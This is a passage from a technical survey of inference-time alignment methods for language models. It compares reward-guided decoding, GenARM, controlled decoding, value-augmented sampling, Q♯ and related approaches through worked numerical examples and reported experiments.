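The inherited labels cause a more practical weakness. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, which shares most of its authors with the PARGS paper, demonstrates it with four answers to one prompt. The best answer and two poor ones start with the same tokens, A, while a middling answer starts with different tokens, B. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best answer beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the poor ones, so A wins once against B and loses twice. Training drives the predicted probability that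 A beats B to 1/3, so A scores 0.69 lower than B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a decoder at λ = 1 will choose B two times out of three, even though the best answer starts with A.

The score therefore depends on which endings appear in the data and how often. If the decoder would probably follow A with one of the poor answers, B is the safer choice. But if guidance at later tokens can still lead from A to the best ending, choosing B is a mistake because it rules that ending out.

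The same paper proposes FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), which gives each prefix the score of its best possible ending. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and a second loss on prefixes of preferred answers:

½ [V(prefix) − max over next tokens v of V(prefix + v)]².

Applying this constraint at every position gives each prefix the score of the best finished answer it can lead to. To make the maximum practical to compute, FaRMA's reward model uses a language model's architecture, with one output for every token in the vocabulary. A single pass then scores all possible next tokens, whereas ARGS and PARGS need a separate evaluation for each of the k candidates.

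The paper proves that, in the ideal limit, no prefix can score higher than one that leads to the best answer. However, because a maximum ignores probability, an opening that the reference model turns into an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts gets the same score as one that it always turns into an equally good answer. In the example with A and B, the maximum after A is 1 and the soft value is 0.62, so FaRMA overestimates the soft value, while PARGS underestimates it.

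In *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, Rashid (2026) concludes that stable reward-guided decoding requires carefully designed token-level reward models.

### GenARM: a language model as the reward model

Xu and colleagues reach a token-level reward by another path. GenARM defines the reward of an answer as the log-probability that a separate language model, π_r, assigns to it:

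r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Training uses the usual loss on pairs of finished answers, with the reward multiplied by a constant β_r. To choose the next token v after a prefix s, the decoder samples from

π(v|s) ∝ π_ref(v|s) · π_r(v|s)^λ.

Like any language model, π_r returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. In the bleach example, the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.61 and "No" 0.30. If π_r gives them 0.1 and 0.4, then multiplying the two models' probabilities at λ = 1 yields 0.061 for "Yes" and 0.120 for "No", so "No" becomes about twice as likely as "Yes".

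Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability does not limit which preferences over whole answers it can express. Log-probabilities are never positive, and the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, but subtracting log Σ_y exp(r(x,y)) from any reward function makes it meet both conditions. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so, as with DPO's implicit reward, every reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form.

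This form also removes much of the freedom that the theorem of Rashid and colleagues relies on. The probability of a prefix under π_r is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions, so once every finished answer has a score, every prefix has one too. In practice, training covers a tiny share of possible answers, and π_r has to extrapolate to the rest. The proof also does not guarantee that token-by-token sampling follows π_opt, because the token probabilities of π_r do not account for how likely the reference model is to write each ending.

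Xu and colleagues trained π_r on harmlessness preferences and inspected its token scores for two replies to a question about handling disagreement. π_r gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". This is a single example that they chose, and because the scores are log-probabilities, a word can also score low just because it is unusual in its context.

### How close GenARM comes to a small DPO model

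GenARM's loss is DPO's loss with the reference model removed. DPO scores an answer by β times a log-ratio, while GenARM uses β_r log π_r(y|x). For a test on the Tulu 2 models, Xu and colleagues also took β = 0.1 and the learning rate from the work that produced Tulu 2's DPO versions.

A developer could also train a small model with DPO and use it to guide a larger one. For each candidate token, the decoder would add

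λ log[π_small-DPO(v|s)/π_small(v|s)]

to the large model's log-probability, where π_small is the small model before DPO. Xu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that steers a large model with the difference between a tuned and an untuned small one. GenARM keeps only the numerator, which saves a pass through the untuned model at every token.

The denominator is useful, though, because it makes the ratio 1 for every token, giving no guidance, if DPO has not yet changed the small model. An untrained π_r, by contrast, is a language model that already strongly favours some tokens over others. If it starts as a copy of π_ref, as in Xu and colleagues' main test, then at λ = 1 the decoder squares the reference probabilities and rescales them. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. This sharpening does not come from human preferences. Training changes π_r, but some of the sharpening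 may remain and could account for part of any improvement over plain sampling.

GenARM's reward is also more sensitive to length than DPO's, because each token adds a negative number to it. A long preferred answer therefore starts with a disadvantage against a short rejected one that training has to overcome. In DPO, the reference model's log-probability offsets most of this effect.

Xu and colleagues stress that DPO ties the result to one reference model, whereas π_r can guide many. This is an advantage over ordinary DPO, but a much smaller one over a DPO-trained guide, which can also steer other models if its untuned counterpart is run alongside it. Both kinds of guide need the same vocabulary as the model they steer, because the formulas combine probabilities for identical tokens. An ARGS-type reward model doesn't need this, because it can take the candidate text as input and return one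 number. The later methods *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) nevertheless keep GenARM's definition of the reward and build on it to balance several preferences at once.

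## How controlled decoding uses a value function

Controlled decoding (CD) guides generation with a value function, which avoids the arbitrary scores that ordinary reward models give to prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues derive a decoding rule from this function and train a prefix scorer to estimate the value function.

### The value function and the tokenwise objective

In CD, only the end marker earns a reward, and every earlier token earns zero. The value of a prefix s is

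V(s) = E[r(x,y)],

where the average runs over the answers y that π_ref produces when it continues from s. The value of a finished answer is its reward. In the running example, half of the answers after A earn 1 and all others earn 0, so the value is 0.5 after A, 0 after B and 0.25 at the prompt.

A decoder that samples like π_ref leaves the value unchanged on average. A decoder π that favours better tokens raises it, and the expected gain at one position is the advantage:

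Adv(s; π) = Σ_v π(v|s) · V(s+v) − V(s),

where s+v is the prefix with token v attached. CD chooses the next-token distribution that maximises

λ · Adv(s; π) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

The KL term here compares two distributions over a single token. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the maximiser is unique:

π(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) · exp(λV(s+v)) / Z(s).

The proof follows the same route as the one for π_opt. Z(s) is a sum over the vocabulary, so it is easy to compute.

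At λ = 1, the rule raises the probability of A from 50% to 62% and the expected value from 0.25 to 0.31, with a KL divergence of 0.03. The optimal policy for whole answers would give A a probability of 65%, because it depends on A's soft value of 0.62 and not on its average value of 0.5. The tokenwise objective is also calculated as if π_ref will write the rest of the answer, although the decoder also steers later tokens.

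### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

Ideally, training would minimise the squared error between the scorer's output and the true value at every prefix. Nobody knows the true values, so Mudgal and colleagues use two substitutes for them.

CD-FUDGE adapts FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021. The reference model writes an answer to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that reward from every prefix of the answer. After opening A, half of these targets are 1 and half are 0, so the squared error is lowest at the correct value of 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss equals, on average, the gradient of the ideal loss, so training converges to the right scorer under certain smoothness and curvature conditions. The proof requires answers sampled from π_ref, because a scorer trained on text from another source would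 learn to predict the rewards of that source's completions.

CD-Q uses the Bellman identity, which relates the value of a prefix to the values one token later:

V(s) = Σ_v π_ref(v|s) · V(s+v) if s is unfinished, and V(s) = r(x,y) if s is a finished answer y.

The update uses the scorer's current estimates as the values on the right-hand side and treats the result as a fixed target. Rewards therefore enter only at the end of each answer, and their effect spreads back to earlier prefixes over many updates.

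CD-FUDGE needs fresh samples from π_ref and a reward for each, but not the model's probabilities. CD-Q can learn from existing answers from any source, provided that each has a reward, but during training it needs π_ref's next-token probabilities and a score for every possible next token. Its theoretical support is also weaker, since Mudgal and colleagues cite a convergence proof only for a modified version of the procedure.

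In one experiment the reward was the logarithm of the answer's length, and both scorers had to predict it for finished answers in a test set. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. Mudgal and colleagues do not explain why, but noisier training targets may be the cause. At the prompt in the running example, a CD-FUDGE target is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43 around the true value of 0.25. Once the scores for A and B are right, CD-Q's target is always 0.25. Until then, errors in those scores carry over to the prompt's target, so CD-Q replaces noise with bias. Both methods have the same exact target for a finished answer, though, so if noisy targets are the cause, the noise from unfinished answers must have affected these predictions through the weights that the scorer uses at every position.

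### Tokens or blocks

Tokenwise CD follows the theorem directly. The procedure matches stochastic ARGS, with V(s+v) in place of the reward model's score.

Blockwise CD makes fewer, larger choices:

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model.
2. Score each resulting prefix with the prefix scorer.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the new prefix until the chosen block contains the end marker.

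There is no λ, and K sets the strength of the steering. The decoder also needs no probabilities from the language model, only samples.

If the block length M is at least the length of the longest answer, the procedure ends after one round with K finished answers. The value of each answer is then its reward, so keeping the highest-valued one is best-of-K. If a trained scorer estimates the values, the procedure matches best-of-K only as closely as the scorer agrees with the reward model. With shorter blocks, the decoder can abandon a poor start early, and the user can begin reading after M tokens.

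Each round is a small best-of-K, and the KL divergences of successive choices add up. The ceiling for one round, multiplied by the number of rounds, therefore gives

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) · E⌈L/M⌉,

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and the brackets round up. For an answer of 96 tokens and K = 4, the bound is 0.64 with a single block, 1.91 with blocks of 32 tokens and 7.64 with blocks of 8. In the length experiment, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL as best-of-50. The bounds are consistent with this if each answer took three blocks, which gives 2.88 for blockwise CD against 2.93 for best-of-50.

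Like best-of-K, blockwise selection favours candidates that the scorer overrates, so it is sensitive to noise. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why blockwise CD-FUDGE performed much worse than blockwise CD-Q in the length experiment. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers improved substantially on the unsteered model.

The helpfulness experiment also varied the block length, M. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL. No blocks longer than 32 tokens were tested, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear. With smaller blocks, the scorer is used for more choices, each based on less new text, so there are more chances for error. But part of the effect may come from plotting the KL bound instead of the actual KL. The bound is too high when samples often repeat, as they do with short blocks. Suppose a block is one token and the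 better of two options has a probability of 10%. Best-of-4 then has a true KL of 0.22, while the bound is 0.64. The curves for small blocks are therefore probably too far to the right.

### Value Augmented Sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues independently developed a very similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024). Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) uses the same formula as tokenwise CD and also learns the average reward from answers that the frozen reference model writes. It differs in its training target, which comes from TD(λ), a standard temporal-difference algorithm. Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the guidance strength.

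With a mixing weight of 1, the target for every prefix is the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. With a weight of 0, the target is the scorer's estimate for the next prefix in the sampled answer. This resembles CD-Q, but it uses only the token the model chose, while CD-Q averages over the whole vocabulary. Intermediate weights blend the final reward with the scorer's estimates for all the prefixes in between. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95. At that setting, the final reward has about half the weight in the target for a prefix 14 tokens from the end, and about 5% for one 60 tokens from the end. Lowering the weight to 0 made summaries slightly worse.

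During generation, VAS scores only the k most likely tokens and gives every other token the average of those k scores. Performance fell considerably without this adjustment, because merely having a score changed a token's odds against the unscored tokens. For example, if all the scores at some position were near −2, a guidance strength of 1 would cut each scored token's odds against the unscored ones by a factor of about 7. Scoring only the top k is common in value-guided decoding, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the same approximation.

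A scorer could instead score every token in the vocabulary in one pass, as FaRMA's does. Mudgal and colleagues describe tokenwise CD as needing one scorer call per generated token, which implies such a design. Han and colleagues tried it with 32,000 outputs and found it hard to train. The outputs for rare tokens remain nearly arbitrary because the data contains few examples of them. Computing the target as an exact average over next tokens, as CD-Q does, worked much worse than using the sampled token. Han and colleagues suspect that the bad estimates for rare tokens distort the average. Restricting the decoder to likely tokens helped a lot, and a different network design helped further, but no version matched a scorer that reads one candidate at a time and returns a single number.

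Han and colleagues' result is consistent with CD-Q's cleaner predictions, because they compared two targets that both rely on the scorer's own estimates, while CD-FUDGE relies on the final reward. But their result suggests that CD-Q's success depends on details of the network as well as on its loss.

### How accurate the scorers are

Mudgal and colleagues checked their scorers by having them pick the preferred answer in 1,500 of Anthropic's helpful-harmless pairs. On test pairs, CD-FUDGE was right 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that supplied their training rewards. With 1,500 pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the two scorers are indistinguishable and both are clearly worse than the reward model.

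Mudgal and colleagues attribute the scorers' lower accuracy to noisy training data, but the training sets also differed. The reward model learned from Anthropic pairs, whereas the scorers learned from answers to Reddit conversations. The scorers were no more accurate on the Anthropic training pairs than on the test pairs, as expected if they had seen neither. The reward model was almost 10 points more accurate on the training pairs. Some of the scorers' shortfall may therefore come from unfamiliar text rather than from learning to predict values.

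The check also used finished answers, while a prefix scorer is used to judge unfinished ones. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on the check necessary but not sufficient. In a more relevant test, Han and colleagues took partial answers, had the model complete each one ten times, and used the mean reward of the completions as the correct value. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the scorer's mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the guided model rose from 0.29 to 0.41. Only three training-set sizes support this relationship. The mean of ten completions is also a noisy estimate, so even a perfect scorer would show some error.

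### Later changes to how the value is learned

Once a scorer trained only on the reference model's answers starts to guide decoding, it has to score prefixes that the reference model rarely writes. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by collecting data in rounds. In each round, the current guided model writes an answer up to a random point, the reference model finishes it, and the scorer trains on the reward from every prefix after that point. Because the reference model always writes the ending, the scorer learns the same quantity in every round.

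Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp") also changes the scorer's prediction from the average final reward to the whole distribution of final rewards, for instance as a histogram. The decoder can then compute the soft value for any β from one trained scorer. After opening A, the learned distribution gives rewards of 0 and 1 equal probability, so the soft value is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.72 at β = 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues mainly tested mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. The average reward is then p, the chance of a correct answer, and p determines the whole reward distribution. CD and Q♯ therefore estimate the same number, but CD adds λp to a token's log-probability, while Q♯ adds log(1 − p + p·e^λ). At λ = 10, which corresponds to the usual Q♯ setting of β = 0.1, CD multiplies the odds of a token with p = 1 over one with p = 0.5 by 148, and Q♯ multiplies them by 2. On GSM8K, a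 set of grade-school word problems, CD raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 77.8% with a KL of 6.39, and Q♯ raised it to 78.4% with a KL of 2.65. The difference in how the methods weight tokens probably explains much of this gap in KL.

Further trials on validation problems separate the effects of the training choices:

| Change in training Q♯ | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
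| Train on all prefixes after the switch, not only the first | 80.5% → 82.3% | 64.5% → 67.4% |
| Replace squared error with a loss for distributions | 81.4% → 82.3% | 65.4% → 67.4% |
| Add a second round of data collection | 82.3% → 83.5% | 67.4% → 68.5% |

For MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the guided model was Llama 3.1 8B. Training on every prefix, which CD-FUDGE already does, helped most. Adding new data from the guided model gained about one point, and a third round gave no major improvement.

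Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, train their scorer with CD-FUDGE's squared error but on different answers. They sample four answers per prompt instead of one, train the scorer, and generate the next round of answers under its guidance. The guided model also writes the endings, unlike in Q♯, so the scorer learns a different quantity. In the running example, a decoder at λ = 2 would steer 88% of answers after A to the good ending, so A's value would rise from 0.5 to 0.88 in the second round. Liu and colleagues also extend blockwise selection to keep several partial answers at once. With B partial answers, the decoder samples B blocks for each and keeps the best B of the B² results.

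Which forecast is more useful depends on how the answer will be completed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that when a search commits to a single prefix, the best score for that prefix is the expected outcome under the procedure that will complete it. Blockwise CD commits after every block and then continues to select. The reference model's average therefore scores a prefix too low when later selection can find a good continuation, which favours Liu and colleagues' approach. The drawback is that each new scorer changes the model whose answers it has to predict.

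*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model. From a chosen prefix, the reference model writes one sampled ending and one greedy ending, which takes the most likely token at every step. A judge picks the better answer, and a network learns how often the sampled one wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two rewards, so win rates can replace reward scores. In practice, PITA averages the win rates before converting them, which introduces an error. If the greedy answer in the running example earns 0, PITA favours A by 0.47, as PARGS does, which falls short of the soft value. The method also needs new judgements of pairs that share a prefix and include a greedy ending, so an ordinary preference dataset is not enough.

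All these methods use a network to predict a prefix's value instead of generating actual continuations. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes a training-free alternative for cases where the prediction is unreliable. The decoder completes the prefix several times and averages the rewards. This estimate is correct on average, but making it precise takes many completions. If half the completions succeed, an estimate from ten of them has a standard error of 0.16, and the decoder has to generate a new set for every candidate at every step.

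## What the theory says about which distribution each method reaches

The KL objective has a single best answer distribution, π_opt, but not all the steering methods would reach it, even with perfect training and unlimited data. DPO would reach it under conditions that real datasets rarely meet in full. CD would reach the optimum of a different, tokenwise objective. Reward-guided decoding would reach π_opt only if its prefix scores matched the soft value, and there is no reason to expect this of ordinary reward models.

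### An example built to separate the methods

The following example takes its rewards from a proof in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, the paper that proposes FaRMA. Suppose the reference model opens with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the answer ends in one of two equally likely ways, with a reward of 6 or −6. After B, the reward is always 4. Let β = λ = 1.

π_opt multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward. This gives weights of 0.25 · e⁶ = 100.9 for the good A answer, 0.25 · e⁻⁶ = 0.0006 for the bad one and 0.5 · e⁴ = 27.3 for B. After rescaling, the good A answer has a probability of 79%, B has 21% and the bad A answer almost none.

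A token-level decoder has to choose between A and B before it knows the ending, so the result depends on how it scores the two openings:

| Prefix score | Scores of A and B | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value (exact optimum) | 5.31 and 4 | 0.79 | 5.57 | 0.72 | 4.85 |
| Mean value (CD) | 0 and 4 | 0.02 | 4.04 | 0.62 | 3.42 |
| Value of the best completion (FaRMA) | 6 and 4 | 0.88 | 5.76 | 0.94 | 4.82 |
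| Zero for every unfinished prefix | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.35 | 4.65 |

The objective is the expected reward minus the KL divergence, and the unsteered model scores 2. All four decoders use the true reward at the last token, so after A they almost always pick the good ending. They differ only in how often they choose A.

The mean value does worst because it averages 6 and −6 to 0, even though the decoder can later avoid the −6 ending. A reward model that scores every unfinished prefix zero does better because it does not affect the first choice. Such scoring is one of the arbitrary solutions that training on finished answers allows. Changing the guidance strength does not solve the mean value's problem. Its expected reward peaks at about 4.4 near λ = 0.3 and then falls towards 4, while the reward of π_opt approaches 6 as β shrinks.

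The example is deliberately extreme, since few single tokens in real text lead to outcomes as far apart as 6 and −6. The table shows how the scores can differ, but it does not show how often the difference matters.

### Why the soft value is exact

When V is the soft value, the normalising sum in the tokenwise rule is exp(V(s)/β), because averaging exp(reward/β) over the endings after each next token, and then over the next tokens, gives the average over all continuations. Steering therefore changes the probability of token v by the factor that appeared in the token-level derivation of DPO:

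exp((V(s+v) − V(s))/β).

For a whole answer, these factors multiply. The value of every intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The product is exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β), which equals exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), the factor in the formula for π_opt. In the example, the factors for the good A answer are 1.57 at the first token and 2.00 at the second. Multiplying its original probability of 0.25 by both factors gives its new probability, 0.79.

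Zhou and colleagues state this result as a theorem and credit it to earlier work. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stepwise solution for a wider class of generators. It mainly studies diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in steps, but its setting also includes language models with a limit on answer length.

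The cancellation fails with the mean value because the normalising sum no longer equals exp(V(s)/β). This is consistent with Mudgal and colleagues' proof that CD solves its own tokenwise objective exactly. But they point out that their experiments measure the KL of the whole answer, which favours PPO and DPO because those methods directly optimise the trade-off between reward and that KL.

### When the mean value is good enough

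The soft value of a prefix lies between the mean and the maximum reward of its continuations. It approaches the mean when the KL penalty β is heavy and the maximum when β is light. In the example, the soft value of A is 1.70 at β = 10, 5.31 at β = 1 and 5.93 at β = 0.1. π_opt favours B when β is above about 3, so CD makes a reasonable choice under a heavy penalty and a poor one under a light penalty.

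The spread of the rewards matters too. If the rewards after a prefix follow a normal distribution, the soft value is

mean + variance/(2β).

When every candidate token leaves the same variance, the second term does not affect the choice, so the mean value gives exact guidance. That guidance becomes inaccurate when some tokens lead to much more uncertain outcomes than others. In most sentences, swapping one word probably changes the variance very little, which may be why CD works better in practice than expected from the table.

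When answers are either right or wrong, the mean and soft values both rise with the chance of success, so they rank the candidate tokens in the same order. CD therefore cannot make the mistake shown in the table, but it can still shift too much probability toward high-value tokens, as it did on GSM8K.

### Should the value depend on the reference model?

The FaRMA paper uses the rewards of 6, −6 and 4 to prove that CD can score the start of the best answer below the start of a worse one. FaRMA's own loss rules out this mistake in the ideal limit. The paper concludes from CD's failure that a value function should depend only on the reward model, because π_ref is the model to be improved and it makes no sense to guide decoding by what π_ref would do.

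The theorem about controlled decoding is correct, but its conclusion holds only if the sole goal is maximum reward. Under a KL penalty, the exact solution uses the soft value, which also depends on π_ref. Reaching an ending that the reference model almost never writes adds a large KL penalty, which a good score has to include.

Suppose the good ending after A has probability 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2. The best-completion score of A is still 6, so the decoder still chooses A 88% of the time. It then forces the rare ending, which raises the KL from 0.94 to 6.34. The expected reward is 5.70, but the objective drops to about −0.6. The soft value of A is now −0.90, so π_opt chooses A less than 1% of the time, which gives an objective of 3.3.

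FaRMA's own decoder still adds the reference model's log-probability to each token's score. This penalises the current token's departure from π_ref, but not the later departures on which the score depends. The omission has little effect when the best completion is reasonably likely, as in the original example, where FaRMA comes within 0.03 of the optimum.

### Borrowing the value from an aligned model

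CD's mean value is too pessimistic about A because it assumes that the unsteered model will finish the answer. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, let a model that already follows the desired preferences finish it instead, typically one trained with DPO. For each of the 10 candidate tokens, the aligned model completes the answer and a reward model scores the result. The decoder then chooses the next token with probability

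π(v|s) ∝ π_aligned(v|s) · exp(score(s+v)/α),

where α plays the same role as β. The formula starts from the aligned model's probabilities rather than those of π_ref, so the method steers a model that is already steered.

In the example, suppose the aligned model is π_opt. It almost always chooses the good ending after A, so A scores 6 and B scores 4. Transfer Q\* with α = 1 raises the probability of A from 79% to 96%, the expected reward from 5.57 to 5.93 and the KL from 0.72 to 1.21, but the objective at β = 1 falls from 4.85 to 4.72. The result is almost exactly π_opt for β = 0.5, which is the optimum under half the KL penalty. Transfer Q\* can therefore earn a higher reward than the DPO model it starts from just by moving further from the reference model, so a fair comparison has to hold the KL equal.

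Chakraborty and colleagues also define the optimal value differently from Zhou and colleagues. Their optimal value is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from a prefix, with no KL penalty. For a language model, this is the value of the best completion, which FaRMA also targets. Chakraborty and colleagues add the KL penalty afterwards, one token at a time. Both papers criticise CD for using the wrong value function, but they disagree about the right one.

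The main theorem limits the shortfall from the highest possible reward to β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) minus a non-negative correction, where π_best always writes the highest-reward answer. In the example, π_ref writes that answer a quarter of the time, so the KL is log 4 and the limit is 1.39 before the correction, while the actual shortfall is 0.07. The guarantee is weaker for real text. If the best answer has 100 tokens and π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5, the KL is 69, and even β = 0.1 allows a shortfall of 6.9 before the correction. The theorem also limits the KL from π_ref to (1/β + T/α) · r_max, where T is the number of tokens and r_max is the largest reward. With T = 128 and the other quantities equal to 1, this allows a KL of 129.

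An available aligned model may have been trained on a different reward from the one a developer wants. To correct for this, Chakraborty and colleagues weight each completion by how much more likely it would be under a model aligned with the desired reward. The weight is proportional to exp((r − r_aligned)/β), where r is the desired reward and r_aligned is the reward the available model was trained on. The correction is exact on average, but the weights can vary widely. At β = 0.1, a completion for which r is higher than r_aligned by 1 gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of one for which they are equal. The algorithm draws only one completion per candidate, so its estimates may be very noisy when the two rewards disagree.

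### How small errors build up

The analysis so far assumes exact scores, but a trained scorer always has some error, and the decoder uses it at every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how errors that look harmless can add up, even when the scorer is trained to estimate the soft value.

Their first example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, which the reference model uses equally often. An answer is acceptable if it contains no c, so the ideal decoder picks a and b with equal probability. Suppose the scorer overrates every acceptable prefix ending in a, so that exp(V/β), the factor by which the decoder multiplies probabilities, is 10% too high. The decoder then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the ideal distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is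 about 0.19 over 100 tokens and about 0.55 over 1,000. For small errors, the distance grows with the square root of the length.

All the answers in this example remain acceptable, so the error distorts the mix of answers without lowering the reward. Their second example does lower it. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the scorer's estimates lag one token behind. The estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but they do not reflect the token being considered. The decoder therefore behaves like the reference model and gets a reward of 0.50, while the optimal policy would get 0.73.

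Madhow and colleagues prove a general limit on the damage. The total variation distance from π_opt is at most

½ · e^(2B) · √(sum over steps of the mean squared value error),

where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β, and the errors are those of the soft value divided by β on the reference model's own output. With B = 1, 100 tokens and a typical error of 0.01 at each, the limit is 0.37. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, B is 10 and the first two factors alone come to about 240 million. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because the strongly steered decoder may spend most of its time on text that the reference model rarely writes.

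Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful results from a small mean squared error in the soft value alone. Scorers usually learn by minimising a mean squared error, so a low validation loss does not by itself show that the guided text will be close to π_opt.

### What backtracking repairs

A scorer that lags one token behind cannot judge the current token, but it can still reveal that the previous one was a mistake. An ordinary decoder has no way to use this information. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the decoder delete tokens. Their method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes:

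1. With probability ½, stay at the current prefix s.
2. Otherwise, give each next token v a weight of π_ref(v|s) · W(s+v), where W is the estimate of exp(V/β), and give the deletion of the last token a weight of W(s).
3. Choose one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

The walk visits a prefix more often if its score is too high, but the high score also makes the walk more likely to back out of it. In the long run these two effects balance. If the exact reward is available for finished answers and every prefix score is correct to within a constant factor, the walk's finished answers come from a distribution as close to π_opt as desired.

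But the walk is slow. For an answer of H tokens, it needs on the order of H² steps, and only about one walk in H stops on a finished answer, so the total is on the order of H³. A simple change reduces this to H², which for 100 tokens still means thousands of steps instead of 100. If the scores are accurate only on average, the proven running time grows with H⁵, and the only guarantee is that typical answers under π_opt will not become too rare.

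In practice the walk can stop at the first finished answer, which saves time, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues used this version to write test cases for a Python function with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Its error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70, against 92 for ordinary guided decoding, with standard errors of 8 and 7. The two methods hardly differed in the proportions of data types or the share of distinct answers. The benefit is clearer in their synthetic three-token task, where it grows with the length of the answer. These tests used rewards of 0 and 1, so they provide little evidence about preference scores for open-ended chat.

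### What DPO needs to reach the optimum

According to Rohatgi and colleagues, errors do not build up in this way when the estimated value function is the exact value function for some other reward. The error in the output then depends only on how far the estimate differs from the true value function, and does not grow further with the length of the answer. A separately trained scorer may not meet this condition, but a DPO model does, because its token probabilities are always optimal for its own implicit reward, as *From r to Q* showed. DPO can still go wrong if that implicit reward differs from the intended one.

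Minimising the DPO loss produces π_opt if there are unlimited preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the language model can give any answer any probability, and the comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers. The first two conditions ensure that the implicit reward gap between the answers in every compared pair equals the true gap. With the third, these gaps determine the whole distribution.

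Each condition can fail in the example with A and B. Suppose every pair compares the good A answer with the bad one. The loss then fixes the odds between these two answers but doesn't constrain the probability of B, so a model that chooses A 99% of the time can have the same loss as one that chooses B 99% of the time. Adding comparisons between B and the bad A answer links all three in theory, but people would prefer the bad A answer to B only about once in 22,000 comparisons. No realistic dataset is enough to estimate that rate accurately enough to recover the gap of 2 between the good A answer and B, so the data has to compare good answers with other good answers.

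Even the right comparison can mislead if there are few labels. People should prefer the good A answer to B 88% of the time, but there is a 28% chance that ten labels will all favour the same answer. The loss then has no minimum at which training would stop, just as when the labels always favour the higher score.

Real networks also share weights between answers. If the data contained only comparisons in which B beat the bad A answer, training would probably make the model less likely to open with A, and therefore less likely to write the good A answer. Online DPO reduces this risk, but it will still miss a good answer that the model hardly ever writes.

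An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that training can fail even when the reference model can produce good answers. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph with d arms to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training had left the model with a shortcut: it picked an arm at random and followed it to the end, so it was right 1/d of the time. With the fine-tuning methods they tried, including DPO, accuracy stayed at 1/d or fell. Q♯ and CD both came close to perfect accuracy. Only the first step required choosing between arms, and a separate scorer could learn that choice without undoing the shortcut. The task is small and artificial, but it shows that training may not reach a loss's optimum even when that optimum is the right one.

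### Does a separate reward model help?

The older two-stage procedure of reward modelling and reinforcement learning has produced the strongest results in fine-tuning, although in theory its separate reward model seems to be an unnecessary step. The procedure starts from the same preference pairs as DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that compressing the pairs into a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling new answers from the language model cannot create any.

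Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found the most support for one based on the fact that, in many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. A simple reward model can then learn the preferences from limited data, and reinforcement learning needs to consider only language models that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all the language models its network can represent, including many that fit the training pairs but are not optimal for any simple reward. The advantage comes from how learning generalises from limited data, so it does not conflict with the proof that both routes have the same ideal solution.

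The explanation predicts little benefit when checking is as hard as generating. It also concerns reinforcement learning and applies only partly to guided decoding. Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument for value functions, and used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. But predicting how an unfinished answer will turn out may be much harder than judging a finished one. Best-of-K avoids this problem because it scores only finished answers.

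### Why best-of-K comes so close

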